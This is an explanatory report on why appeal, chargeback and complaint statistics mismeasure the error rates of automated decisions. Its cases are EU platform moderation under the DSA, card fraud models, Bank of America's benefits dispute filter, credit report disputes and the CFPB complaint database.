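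The court may never have to decide how accurate nH Predict is. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed claims such as negligence and unfair insurance practices but let a breach-of-contract claim continue (Hilton, *Minnesota judge*). The main issue now is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) notes that the court has refused to give the plaintiffs the tool's source code or underlying data. Without them, the plaintiffs would find it difficult to measure the tool's errors.

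As of September 2026, the court hadn't certified a class action, so the plaintiffs were still individual patients and their families. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had given them until December 31, 2026 to request certification and wanted the case ready for trial in December 2027. On September 1, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. Georgetown Law's latest listed filing is another scheduling order, dated September 18.

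## Appeals against content moderation decisions

Online platforms in the European Union have to disclose whether they used automation when they remove a post, whereas insurers' public figures don't show which denials involved a model. Users also contest tens of millions of platform decisions, so platform data should be better suited to measuring a model's errors. TikTok has used appeals to calculate the accuracy of its moderation software, but results based on appeals depend heavily on the choice of denominator.

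### From automated removal to outside review

The right to appeal comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024.

On TikTok, software checks each new post while only the uploader can see it. The software includes image recognition models, keyword lists and tools that recognize copies of known violations, according to TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023). It removes the clearest violations automatically and passes less certain cases to human moderators. Social Media Today (2026) reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

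Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) reproduces one that TikTok issued in May 2026 after removing content for harassment and bullying. TikTok used automation both to detect the violation and to decide on the removal. The explanation mostly restates the general rule, so the user may not learn which sentence or image was the problem. GFF, a German civil rights organization, argues in a complaint about TikTok that users who don't know why the platform acted can't effectively challenge the decision.

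Under Article 20, the user can file an internal complaint, and the platform reviews its own decision. Qualified staff must supervise these reviews, so the platform can't just rerun the same model.

A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes how one such body works. The Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and users can submit a dispute for free. It first checks that the case is within its scope, then asks the platform for the content. Its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. This takes 65 days on average. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to obey the ruling.

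In one case, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre sided with the photographer and recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

### Appeals by people who reported a post

Someone who reports a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up. These appeals can reveal some posts that were wrongly left up, which the posters themselves would not appeal, but only if someone reported them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the format for platforms' transparency reports, has a separate line for complaints about decisions not to act on a user's report.

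Platforms need to keep appeals against removals separate from appeals against decisions to leave posts up. If a platform makes its hate speech model stricter, wrongful removals will probably rise and wrongful decisions to leave posts up will probably fall, but a combined reversal rate could stay the same.

Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, does report them separately. For appeals by affected users, it lists 3,488 approvals, 3,935 rejections and 865 duplicates. It reports an approval rate of 42%, but the rate would be 47% if duplicates were excluded from the denominator.

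### Thirty percent of appeals or 0.6% of removals

Since the Digital Services Act took effect, users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% covers only decisions that users contested.

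Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. A critic could correctly say that the platform reversed 30% of appeals, and the company could correctly say that it reversed only 0.6% of removals, but neither figure is the error rate. The worst-case bounds on the error rate, calculated as for insurance denials, are 0.6% and 98.6%.

Suppose experts check a random sample of the removals and find that 5% were wrong. The platform would then have wrongly removed about 50,000 posts and restored 12% of them. The true error rate would be about eight times the company's figure and a sixth of the critic's.

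Making appeals harder to file can change both the overturn rate and the share of removals reversed, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the platform adds a page of questions to the appeal form, and half of the 20,000 users give up. If most of those users had weak cases, the platform might reverse 5,000 of the remaining 10,000 appeals. The overturn rate would rise from 30% to 50%, while reversals would fall from 0.6% to 0.5% of removals. If the questions mainly put off people who were short of time or unsure of the language, more users with strong cases would give up, and the overturn rate might not rise.

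Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the complaints that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the decisions concerned. The rates varied enormously between services:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
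| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The reversal rate seems to be a weaker measure of error than Maynard suggests in calling it the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which suggests that it receives many hopeless appeals. Those would lower its reversal rate even if its removals were no more accurate than TikTok's. At SHEIN, an online marketplace, some reversals may result from new paperwork rather than an error in the original decision, as with insurance appeals.

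Changes in appeal outcomes over time are also hard to interpret. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy examines Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled in late 2024 to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was wrongly acting against more posts, which is probably right. This doesn't show that Meta's decisions had become much less accurate, because twice as many actions at a constant error rate would also produce twice as many mistakes.

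### Reviews and default rulings at Appeals Centre Europe

An outside reviewer should provide better evidence than a platform grading itself. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
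| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default ruling for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre can issue a default ruling if the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days. No reviewer has looked at the post in these cases, so the ruling doesn't show whether the platform was right. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases it reviewed. Including default rulings would raise that figure to 88%.

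Some published figures combine default rulings with rulings based on a review of the content. After the Centre had ruled on 1,500 disputes, Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that it had overturned more than three quarters of the platforms' decisions, including cases where the platform hadn't provided the content. Maynard reports that 85.5% of all out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platforms, but doesn't separate out default rulings. Default rulings made up most of the Centre's decisions, so they probably account for much of that figure too.

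Default rulings are most common in disputes over suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, but the Centre received and reviewed the relevant content in fewer than 150. In some cases the platforms said they couldn't find the content, and in others they sent only the user's profile text. The Centre overturned about a third of the suspensions it could review. If platforms find it easier to supply content when the violation is obvious, the suspensions it couldn't review could include a larger share of mistakes, but nobody outside the platforms can check this.

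The 59% also combines different kinds of error. Adding up the Centre's figures for each platform gives approximate totals:

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| A decision to leave content up | 2,160 | 63% |
| The removal of their content | 590 | 52% |
| The suspension of their account | 130 | 35% |

About three quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content that platforms had left up. The 59% figure therefore mostly reflects complaints about too little moderation, and is not proof that platforms censor too much.

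About half of the cases about posts that platforms left up came from three civil society organizations, which submit disputes partly to document patterns of hate speech. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Organizations like this know the platforms' rules and can pick strong examples, so their success rate doesn't show how often platforms wrongly leave reported posts up. It can still point to a specific weakness, since most of digiQ's cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms hadn't assessed.

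Overturn rates also differed widely by subject. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but 31% of decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation. It reviewed more than four times as many hate speech cases, so they count for much more in the average.

The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organizations' disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out. The platforms rejected the others or didn't respond. If a platform measured its errors only by the reversals it accepted, it would count nearly all of these cases as correct moderation decisions.

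### How TikTok calculates its accuracy

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. TikTok has used several:

| Period | Reported figure | What TikTok counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 94% accuracy | Appealed videos and ads that it didn't reinstate |
| October to December 2023 | 98.6% accuracy | Videos and ads for which it "upheld or maintained" the original decision |
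| January to June 2025 | 99.2% accuracy | Not stated in its announcement |
| July to December 2025 | 97.6% precision | Automated decisions "confirmed as correct" |

The first definition is the share of appeals that failed, which would give an accuracy of 70% in the example with 1,000,000 removals. The second definition, from TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, is no longer limited to appealed posts. "Maintained" probably includes decisions that nobody challenged, in which case the same example would give 99.4%.

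TikTok's reported error rate fell from 6% to 1.4% when it changed the definition and began counting a broader range of automated actions, so the fall is poor evidence that the software improved. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) presents the 99.2% figure for early 2025 as continued improvement on 99.12% six months earlier, but it's hard to know what improved without a stated method.

The 97.6% figure covers automated decisions in the second half of 2025. The wording that Social Media Today quotes from TikTok doesn't make clear whether experts checked a random sample of removals or "confirmed" only means that no appeal succeeded. A random sample would give a real estimate of precision. The absence of a successful appeal would be much weaker evidence, because every mistake that went unappealed would count as correct.

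In those six months, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided, so the September 2023 method would have given an accuracy of roughly 54%. It is therefore very unlikely that TikTok went back to that method. By contrast, its 7.1 million reversals equal 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative, which is close to the 2.4% error rate implied by a precision of 97.6%. This comparison is rough because some complaints concern human decisions or posts that TikTok left up.

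The 97.6% could be based on either appeals or sampled review. The reporting rules require TikTok to explain its method alongside the figure, and that explanation is worth checking before using the 97.6% as a measure of precision.

### Checking the platforms' figures against each other

Since July 2025, large platforms have had to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed. Appeals against removals are mainly evidence about precision.

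Together, the three measures imply how common rule-breaking posts were in the set of posts that the platform evaluated. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall, and v the share of posts that broke the rules. The system missed v(1−R) of all posts and wrongly removed vR(1−P)/P. These errors must add up to 1−A, so

**v = (1−A) / [(1−R) + R(1−P)/P]**

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Applying the formula to four of them gives very different results:

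| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |

YouTube's figures could describe ordinary uploads, but TikTok's could do so only if 96% of what people post there breaks the rules. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, even allowing for rounding. A platform may simply have averaged results from several systems, in which case the formula wouldn't hold. Even then, it would be a mistake to rank these platforms by their reported accuracy.

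TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% may actually measure how much of its enforcement is automated. The company gave the same figure for the share of violating content that its automated systems dealt with without human review. True recall would also have to count the rule-breaking posts that both the software and the moderators missed, and TikTok can't count those without searching for them.

Even the number of removals is uncertain. Platforms must send each statement of reasons to a public EU database and also publish totals in their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that the two sources often disagree. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains 169.2 million. TikTok's 7.1 million reversals would be 2.8% of the reported total and 4.2% of the database total. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user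 content, but the database contains about 170,000. All eight platforms they studied had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness.

A platform could avoid most of these difficulties by having people judge a random sample of its decisions. Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's trust and safety team, points out that platforms can see everything on their own services, so they can sample posts directly instead of waiting for users to object. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision, recall and reversal rates, but said reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

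Sampling would also help test whether filters miss more hate speech in Slovak than in more widely spoken languages, as digiQ's disputes suggest. If they do, recall should be lower for Slovak. The rules require large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead.

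## Chargebacks and customer disputes

Platforms hear from users about both posts they wrongly removed and posts they wrongly left up. Banks and shops that screen card payments for fraud hear mostly about the fraudulent payments they let through.

### What each payment outcome reveals

When someone pays by card, a fraud model scores the payment. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a first check that has to finish within a hundred milliseconds, and a slower, more accurate one after the payment has gone through. The second check sends alerts to investigators, who block the card if they confirm fraud. This can take from a few minutes to several days.

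| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | Missed fraud. The cardholder may dispute it. | Correct approval. Most buyers do nothing, but some dispute it anyway. |
| **Declined** | Correct decline. No money moves, so there is nothing to charge back. | False decline. No chargeback. The customer may retry, phone the bank or leave. |
| **Sent to an investigator** | The investigator may confirm the fraud. | The investigator may clear the payment. |

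A cardholder who disputes a payment contacts the bank that issued the card. The bank decides whether the card network's rules make the merchant liable. If so, the bank takes the money back from the merchant, who can accept the loss or send evidence that the payment was valid. If the bank and the merchant still disagree, the network decides.

For *Chargebacks* (2016), Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan collected data from companies that together processed more than 20% of US card purchases authorized without a PIN. From October 2013 to September 2014, merchants received 1.6 chargebacks for every 10,000 Visa and Mastercard sales, and about half had a fraud code. Where the data allowed a comparison, the rate was 29 per 10,000 for remote purchases, such as online orders, and 0.6 for purchases in person.

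Cardholders disputed $9.8 billion in US credit card charges in 2024, resulting in $5.9 billion in chargebacks, according to the CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025). These amounts were about 0.27% and 0.16% of the $3.6 trillion cardholders spent. On general-purpose cards, 40% of disputes concerned recurring charges, such as subscriptions, that the customer had cancelled, which a fraud model isn't designed to catch.

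### Customers the model wrongly turns away

*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month test of Daredevil, a system that asks customers to verify their card when an app flags a payment as suspicious. Daredevil blocked 4,862 payments and passed 7,612, of which only 12 led to chargebacks. The company running the app didn't share data on how many of the blocked customers were genuine.

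The paper calls 12 out of 7,612, or 0.16%, the false negative rate. That term normally means the share of frauds that a system misses, which can't be calculated without knowing how many frauds it blocked. The same 12 chargebacks could mean that Daredevil missed 0.25% of the known frauds, if all 4,862 blocked payments were fraudulent, or half of them, if only 12 were. In the second case, it also turned away 4,850 honest customers.

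A company that judges its fraud model by chargebacks can therefore make the model worse while its figures improve. Suppose 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The model blocks 150 of them along with 500 genuine payments, and victims dispute all 50 of the frauds it missed. If the company makes the model stricter, it might block 170 frauds and 2,000 genuine payments. Chargebacks would fall from 50 to 30, but total errors would rise from 550 to 2,030. (A missed fraud may cost more than a lost sale, but the company needs to count both to compare them.)

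Official fraud statistics don't capture false declines, which are legitimate payments blocked as suspected fraud, because they count money lost to fraud. A company could measure false declines by approving a small random share of the payments its model would block, then waiting for disputes. It would lose some money to fraud, and a few fraudulent payments would go undisputed, but it would gain evidence about customers who would otherwise shop elsewhere without complaining.

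### Why a chargeback is an imperfect fraud label

Developers often train fraud models on past payments, using chargebacks to identify the fraudulent ones. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) lists several problems with this, including that chargeback requests arrive nearly a month after the payment and that some have nothing to do with fraud. In the 2013–14 data, about 20% of Visa and Mastercard chargebacks were for processing or authorization errors, which a bank can raise without a complaint from the cardholder.

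Some people also report fraud on purchases they made themselves. The industry calls this friendly fraud or first-party fraud, and it includes honest confusion, such as not recognizing a shop's name on a statement. The bank's code reflects what the cardholder reported, so the chargeback figures don't separate these cases from theft. The available estimates come from companies with a stake in the matter:

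| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Visa's *Friendly fraud* | About 20% of fraud disputes |
| PaymentsJournal's *On Demand Webinar Understanding First Party Fraud Chargebacks* | 10% of chargebacks according to financial institutions, 23% according to US merchants |
| Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) | 43.8% of chargebacks, from a survey of more than 250 merchants |

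Merchants lose money when these disputes succeed, and Chargebacks911 sells chargeback management services, so the higher estimates deserve some suspicion. Still, in research by Mastercard and Datos Insights, 48% of consumers said they had disputed at least one charge that they later realized was legitimate (Mastercard's *First-party fraud*).

Even Visa's fairly low estimate matters for training. Of every 1,000 chargebacks in the 2013–14 data, about 533 had a fraud code. If 20% of those were for genuine purchases, only about 426 were real fraud. A developer who labeled every chargeback as fraud would then be wrong more often than right. Using only the fraud codes would reduce the mistakes to about 107. (This combines a global estimate with old US data, so it is only a rough illustration.)

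The final result of a dispute doesn't establish whether there was fraud either. Merchants bore about 80% of Visa and Mastercard chargebacks by number. Hayashi and colleagues point out that merchants don't always contest small chargebacks, because gathering the evidence can cost more than the sale. An uncontested chargeback may therefore be a false report. In other cases, the merchant refunds the customer directly and there is no chargeback.

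Many real frauds are missing from the chargeback data too. A cardholder who rarely checks statements may never report a fraud, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes. Even when the victim reports it, the bank may have to absorb the loss because it can't charge the purchase back. In 2013, merchants bore about 71% of losses from remote fraud on US signature debit cards, but only 18% of losses from in-person fraud. At the time, a bank generally couldn't charge back a purchase made with a counterfeit card if the merchant had followed the rules. A model trained only on chargebacks would have missed much of the in-person fraud that banks already knew about.

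These rules can also change. In October 2015, card networks made merchants without chip readers liable for some in-person fraud that banks had previously paid for. Such a merchant could have received more chargebacks afterwards even if the amount of fraud and the merchant's fraud model had stayed the same.

Banks' own fraud records are broader than chargebacks. In the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, larger US debit card issuers reported fraud losses of $17.63 per $10,000 spent, more than double the 2011 rate. Merchants bore 49.9% of the losses, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%, up from less than 2% in 2011. Hayashi (2026) found in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* that cardholders' losses were still rising for both in-person and remote payments. So chargeback records exclude a lot of fraud that customers or banks paid for.

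### Two streams of fraud labels

In 2015, Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed a way to train fraud models on two kinds of labels. The first kind comes from investigators, who check a small number of alerts soon after the payment. The second comes from customers, whose disputes arrive later and can concern any approved payment. If nobody disputes a payment in time, it counts as genuine.

If a bank trained a fraud model on investigators' labels and dispute-based labels together, the investigators' labels would have little influence. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, investigators check 100 of them, and disputes take 30 days to arrive. The bank would have 3,000 investigators' labels from the past month and 3 million labels for the previous month's payments, based on whether customers disputed them. Only about one label in a thousand would be recent, so a new type of fraud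 would hardly affect the model.

The checked payments are also unusual, because the model selected them as suspicious. Perhaps 40% are fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of all payments. A model trained only on them would represent ordinary customers inaccurately and would learn nothing about frauds that an earlier model had scored as safe, which are discovered only through disputes.

The solution was to train a separate classifier on each stream and combine their scores. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same arrangement, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

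**fraud score = w × score from investigators' labels + (1 − w) × score from delayed labels**

This approach uses recent labels without letting older ones outweigh them, but neither stream covers payments that the system declined and nobody investigated. *FAA Framework* (2025) recommends a third source of labels, investigations of randomly chosen transactions, to find fraud patterns that existing models miss. It also tests whether language models can carry out the investigations. If they do, the labels will be model outputs that also need checking.

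In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) uses random checks to decide when a bank has enough evidence to approve or block payments automatically. Payments in score ranges without enough evidence stay with human analysts. Deng also proves that a bank can't use old labels to guarantee today's error rate without assuming something about how quickly fraud changes.

Suppose a bank wants to approve low-scoring payments automatically only if at most 0.5% of them are fraudulent. In a simplified version of Deng's test, analysts would have to check 598 random payments and find no fraud to be 95% confident that the rate is within that limit, because 0.995^598 is just under 5%. If those checks are 30 days old on average, and the bank allows for fraud rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, it has to show that the rate was at most 0.2%. That takes 1,497 checks with no fraud, so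 slow labels also increase the number of checks the bank needs.

Deng simulated such checks on three sets of financial-crime data, assuming that fraud didn't change over time. On the first, the method automated 84.4% of decisions, but people still reviewed 24.1% of cases because some automated decisions were selected for checking. The bank has to wait longer to automate if it runs too few checks, but running too many takes up the analyst time that automation was supposed to save.

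### When software decides the dispute

Disputes are a useful check on a fraud model partly because a person investigates them. Bank of America replaced that investigation with an automated filter for people whose unemployment benefits had been stolen.

During the pandemic, the bank issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. When a cardholder reported a payment or withdrawal they hadn't made, staff could compare its location with the person's home, look at cash machine footage or call the cardholder. After reports surged in the summer of 2020, the bank introduced what it called a fraud filter, which was a simple set of rules rather than a trained model. From September 28, if a report matched any of three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and, for most of the next six months, froze the account.

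According to CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports this way before it stopped in June 2021. The order doesn't include the total number of rejections, so the filter's error rate is unknown. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Federal regulators fined it a total of $225 million (CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*).

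The bank ran the filter on old reports from California and found more than 11,000 that matched the indicators. Staff had already investigated these reports and paid the cardholders. The bank could have tested the filter by reviewing a sample of the cases to see whether the filter or the staff had been right. Instead, it reversed all of the payments. Until at least December 2021, it corrected a reversal only if the cardholder asked it to reconsider.

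Complaining was difficult for California cardholders, who could report theft only by phone. Average waits for the claims department, across all the bank's prepaid cards, were nearly two hours in May and June 2020 and more than an hour that autumn. To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to verify their identity with the state's employment department, which answered and resolved just 1% of incoming calls in August. Until March 2021, the only exception was for people claiming particular hardship whose complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. A count of successful complaints would therefore mostly have reflected who had that kind of help.

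The filter's mistakes could also contaminate fraud data. If the bank treated the filter's rejections as correct when training a model, it would label thousands of real thefts as genuine transactions. The model would then learn to approve similar thefts, and the filter could reject victims' reports of those too. Nothing in the order indicates that Bank of America did this, but any company that trains on automated dispute decisions runs the same risk.

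In *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021), a federal court barred the bank from using the filter's results to decide Californians' claims. In June 2026, the bank asked the court to stop treating the cardholders as a class, citing new evidence of benefits fraud (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). In August, Judge Gonzalo Curiel ruled that more than 100,000 Californians could take most of their claims to trial (Daily Journal, 2026, *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*). The ruling doesn't establish that the bank is liable.

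### Checking credit reports without waiting for disputes

Lenders use credit reports and the scores calculated from them to decide whom to accept and what to charge. If a report lists someone else's unpaid loan, a scoring model can work as intended and still produce a misleading score.

US consumers can dispute an error in their credit report with the bureau that holds it. The bureau typically translates the complaint into a standard code, such as one meaning that the account belongs to somebody else, and sends it electronically to the lender that supplied the data. The lender checks its own records and replies. If those records contain the same mistake, a quick check may wrongly confirm the data. A lender that refuses someone because of a report has to tell them about their right to dispute it, but a person who hasn't applied for anything may have no reason to check their report.

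In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, looked for errors in credit reports without waiting for consumers to dispute them. The 1,001 randomly selected participants each reviewed their reports from all three national bureaus with a trained helper. Those who found possible errors were encouraged to dispute them, and the scoring company FICO calculated how the errors affected their scores.

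| What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Consumers who found a possible error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Consumers with an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute | About 20% |
| Consumers whose errors could lead to worse loan or insurance terms | 5% |
| Reports with an error that could change the price of credit | 2.2% |

Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013) gives the first and third figures, the FTC gives the second, and the Utah Legislature's *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* gives the last. The last two rows differ partly because each person had up to three reports. An error rate quoted from this study is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of these they mean.

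The CFPB estimated in 2012 that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers with active credit had disputed anything with the bureaus. Even if all those disputes were justified, that is at most a fifth of the share who had a correctable error in the FTC study. This suggests that most people with errors hadn't complained, though the comparison isn't exact because an error can stay on a report for years before anyone disputes it.

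The FTC study still relied on disputes to confirm the errors that participants found. An error wouldn't count as corrected if a bureau wrongly rejected the dispute, and a correct entry could count as an error if a lender accepted the dispute without checking it. When the FTC later followed up with participants whose disputes hadn't been resolved in their favor, most still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong.

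## Public complaint databases

When a dispute with a credit bureau fails, the consumer can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB takes complaints about most consumer financial products and publishes part of each one, so outsiders can look for patterns across thousands of companies.

### From complaint form to public record

Suppose a bank freezes a woman's checking account because its fraud model flagged a deposit. She fills in a form on the CFPB's website, choosing a product ("Checking or savings account") and an issue ("Managing an account"), each with narrower subcategories. She then names the bank and describes what happened in her own words, which the CFPB calls the narrative.

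The CFPB forwards most complaints to the company within a day. The company has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if it sends an interim explanation. It closes the complaint by paying money, by providing other relief such as restoring access to the account, or by giving only an explanation. It can also return the complaint without addressing it, for instance if it suspects fraud or thinks an unauthorized third party sent the complaint.

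The CFPB publishes a complaint once the company has responded or after 15 days, whichever comes first. According to the CFPB's *How we share complaint data*, the public record includes the product, issue, company, state and type of response. Some complaints never appear, such as those about banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which the CFPB passes to other regulators.

*Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (CFPB, 2015) also allowed the public to read complaint narratives if the consumer agreed and the CFPB had removed personal details. This public access ended on August 14, 2026 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*).

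### The database in late 2026

The CFPB still accepts complaints and publishes the coded fields. A 2010 law requires it to collect and respond to complaints, but it considers publishing narratives optional. The CFPB argues that narratives are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and can mislead consumers. It withdrew its charts of the data and moved the narratives it had already published to its online reading room for public records. In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, Pluta (2026) argues that removing narratives hurts consumers.

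Since February, people filing a complaint with the CFPB have had to click through three extra pages, which tell them to dispute credit report errors with the credit bureau first (Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026)). People who create an online account must also verify an email address and a mobile number. Consumer advocates expected the extra pages to reduce submissions, but the CFPB sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints from January to September 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, counted the same way (Bracken, 2026, *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*). Some people may still have given up, since growth from other causes could have offset the complaints they didn't file.

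The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has a legal duty to handle complaints, but its future is less certain. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, and a plan to cut its workforce by 67% is in litigation, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In September, a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's attempt to halt the CFPB's funding was unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

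### How mass filing changes the totals

CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

In 2025, 88% of complaints were about credit reports or similar consumer reports, such as background checks, so a chart of total complaints mostly shows complaints about these reports. All other products together accounted for about 829,000 complaints.

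Complaints also outnumber the people who file them. A person can file complaints against up to four companies in one session on the website, so someone who finds the same error at all three national credit bureaus may file three complaints, plus a fourth against the lender that supplied the data.

The CFPB attributes much of the growth in complaints to credit repair companies, which charge people to improve their credit records, and to influencers who encourage followers to complain. It says some businesses dispute accurate information to raise a client's score. AI tools can also file complaints on someone's behalf.

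Suppose 1,000 people each find a real error in their credit reports and file one complaint. A credit repair company then signs up 500 clients whose reports are accurate. It complains to four companies for each client, and does so again three months later with new wording. The total rises from 1,000 complaints to 5,000, but the number of errors hasn't changed, so only a fifth of the complaints concern a real error.

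It is hard to say how much of the growth in complaints comes from fraudulent or unauthorized filings. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud and 63,200 because of an unauthorized third party, together about 9% of those the CFPB sent them. But a single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns. That bureau might attract far more abuse than its competitors, or it might reject complaints that they would investigate. The 9% also omits complaints from filers who successfully hid their involvement.

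The CFPB says it can't rely on its complaint data to reflect actual market conditions, but the GAO found the same data reliable enough to describe trends in the number and types of complaints sent to companies. Both can be right, because an accurate count of complaints can be a poor measure of how often companies make mistakes. The GAO couldn't verify the CFPB's concerns about the submissions, and the CFPB didn't answer its questions about how it maintains and analyzes the data.

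### Reading the company's response

The company's response might seem to separate justified complaints from the rest. These are the responses for four products in 2025:

| Product | Money | Other relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or consumer reporting | Under 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Credit card | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Checking or savings | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Mortgage | 2% | 3% | 91% |

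A credit bureau can delete a line from a report at little cost, while a mortgage company may have to give up money. Companies also decide the outcome of complaints against them, and the CFPB doesn't verify the result. The data therefore don't show that credit reporting complaints are eight times as likely to be justified as mortgage complaints.

Companies use the categories differently. The CFPB found that they had different definitions of "non-monetary relief" and issued a new manual to standardize them. Differences in record-keeping also affect whether companies report that a consumer had disputed the problem with the credit bureau before complaining. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers said they had. Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of complaints in 2024 and early 2025, and TransUnion for about 30%, but Experian reported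 prior disputes at least as often as consumers did. Differences in how truthfully the three bureaus' customers answer probably don't explain a gap this large.

Changes within one company can be more informative. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favor in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. Over a similar period, Experian returned more complaints without addressing them. The drop is good evidence that Experian changed how it handled complaints, which is worth investigating. It reveals little about whether Experian's credit reports became more or less accurate.

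### Why algorithmic errors are hard to find

The woman with the frozen account knows she can't withdraw her money, but she probably doesn't know that a model flagged her deposit. The bank may tell her only that it suspected fraud and that her account agreement allows it to restrict access. The public database will then list her complaint as a problem managing a checking account, closed with an explanation. A clerk's typing error or a correct decision to stop a scam could produce the same entry.

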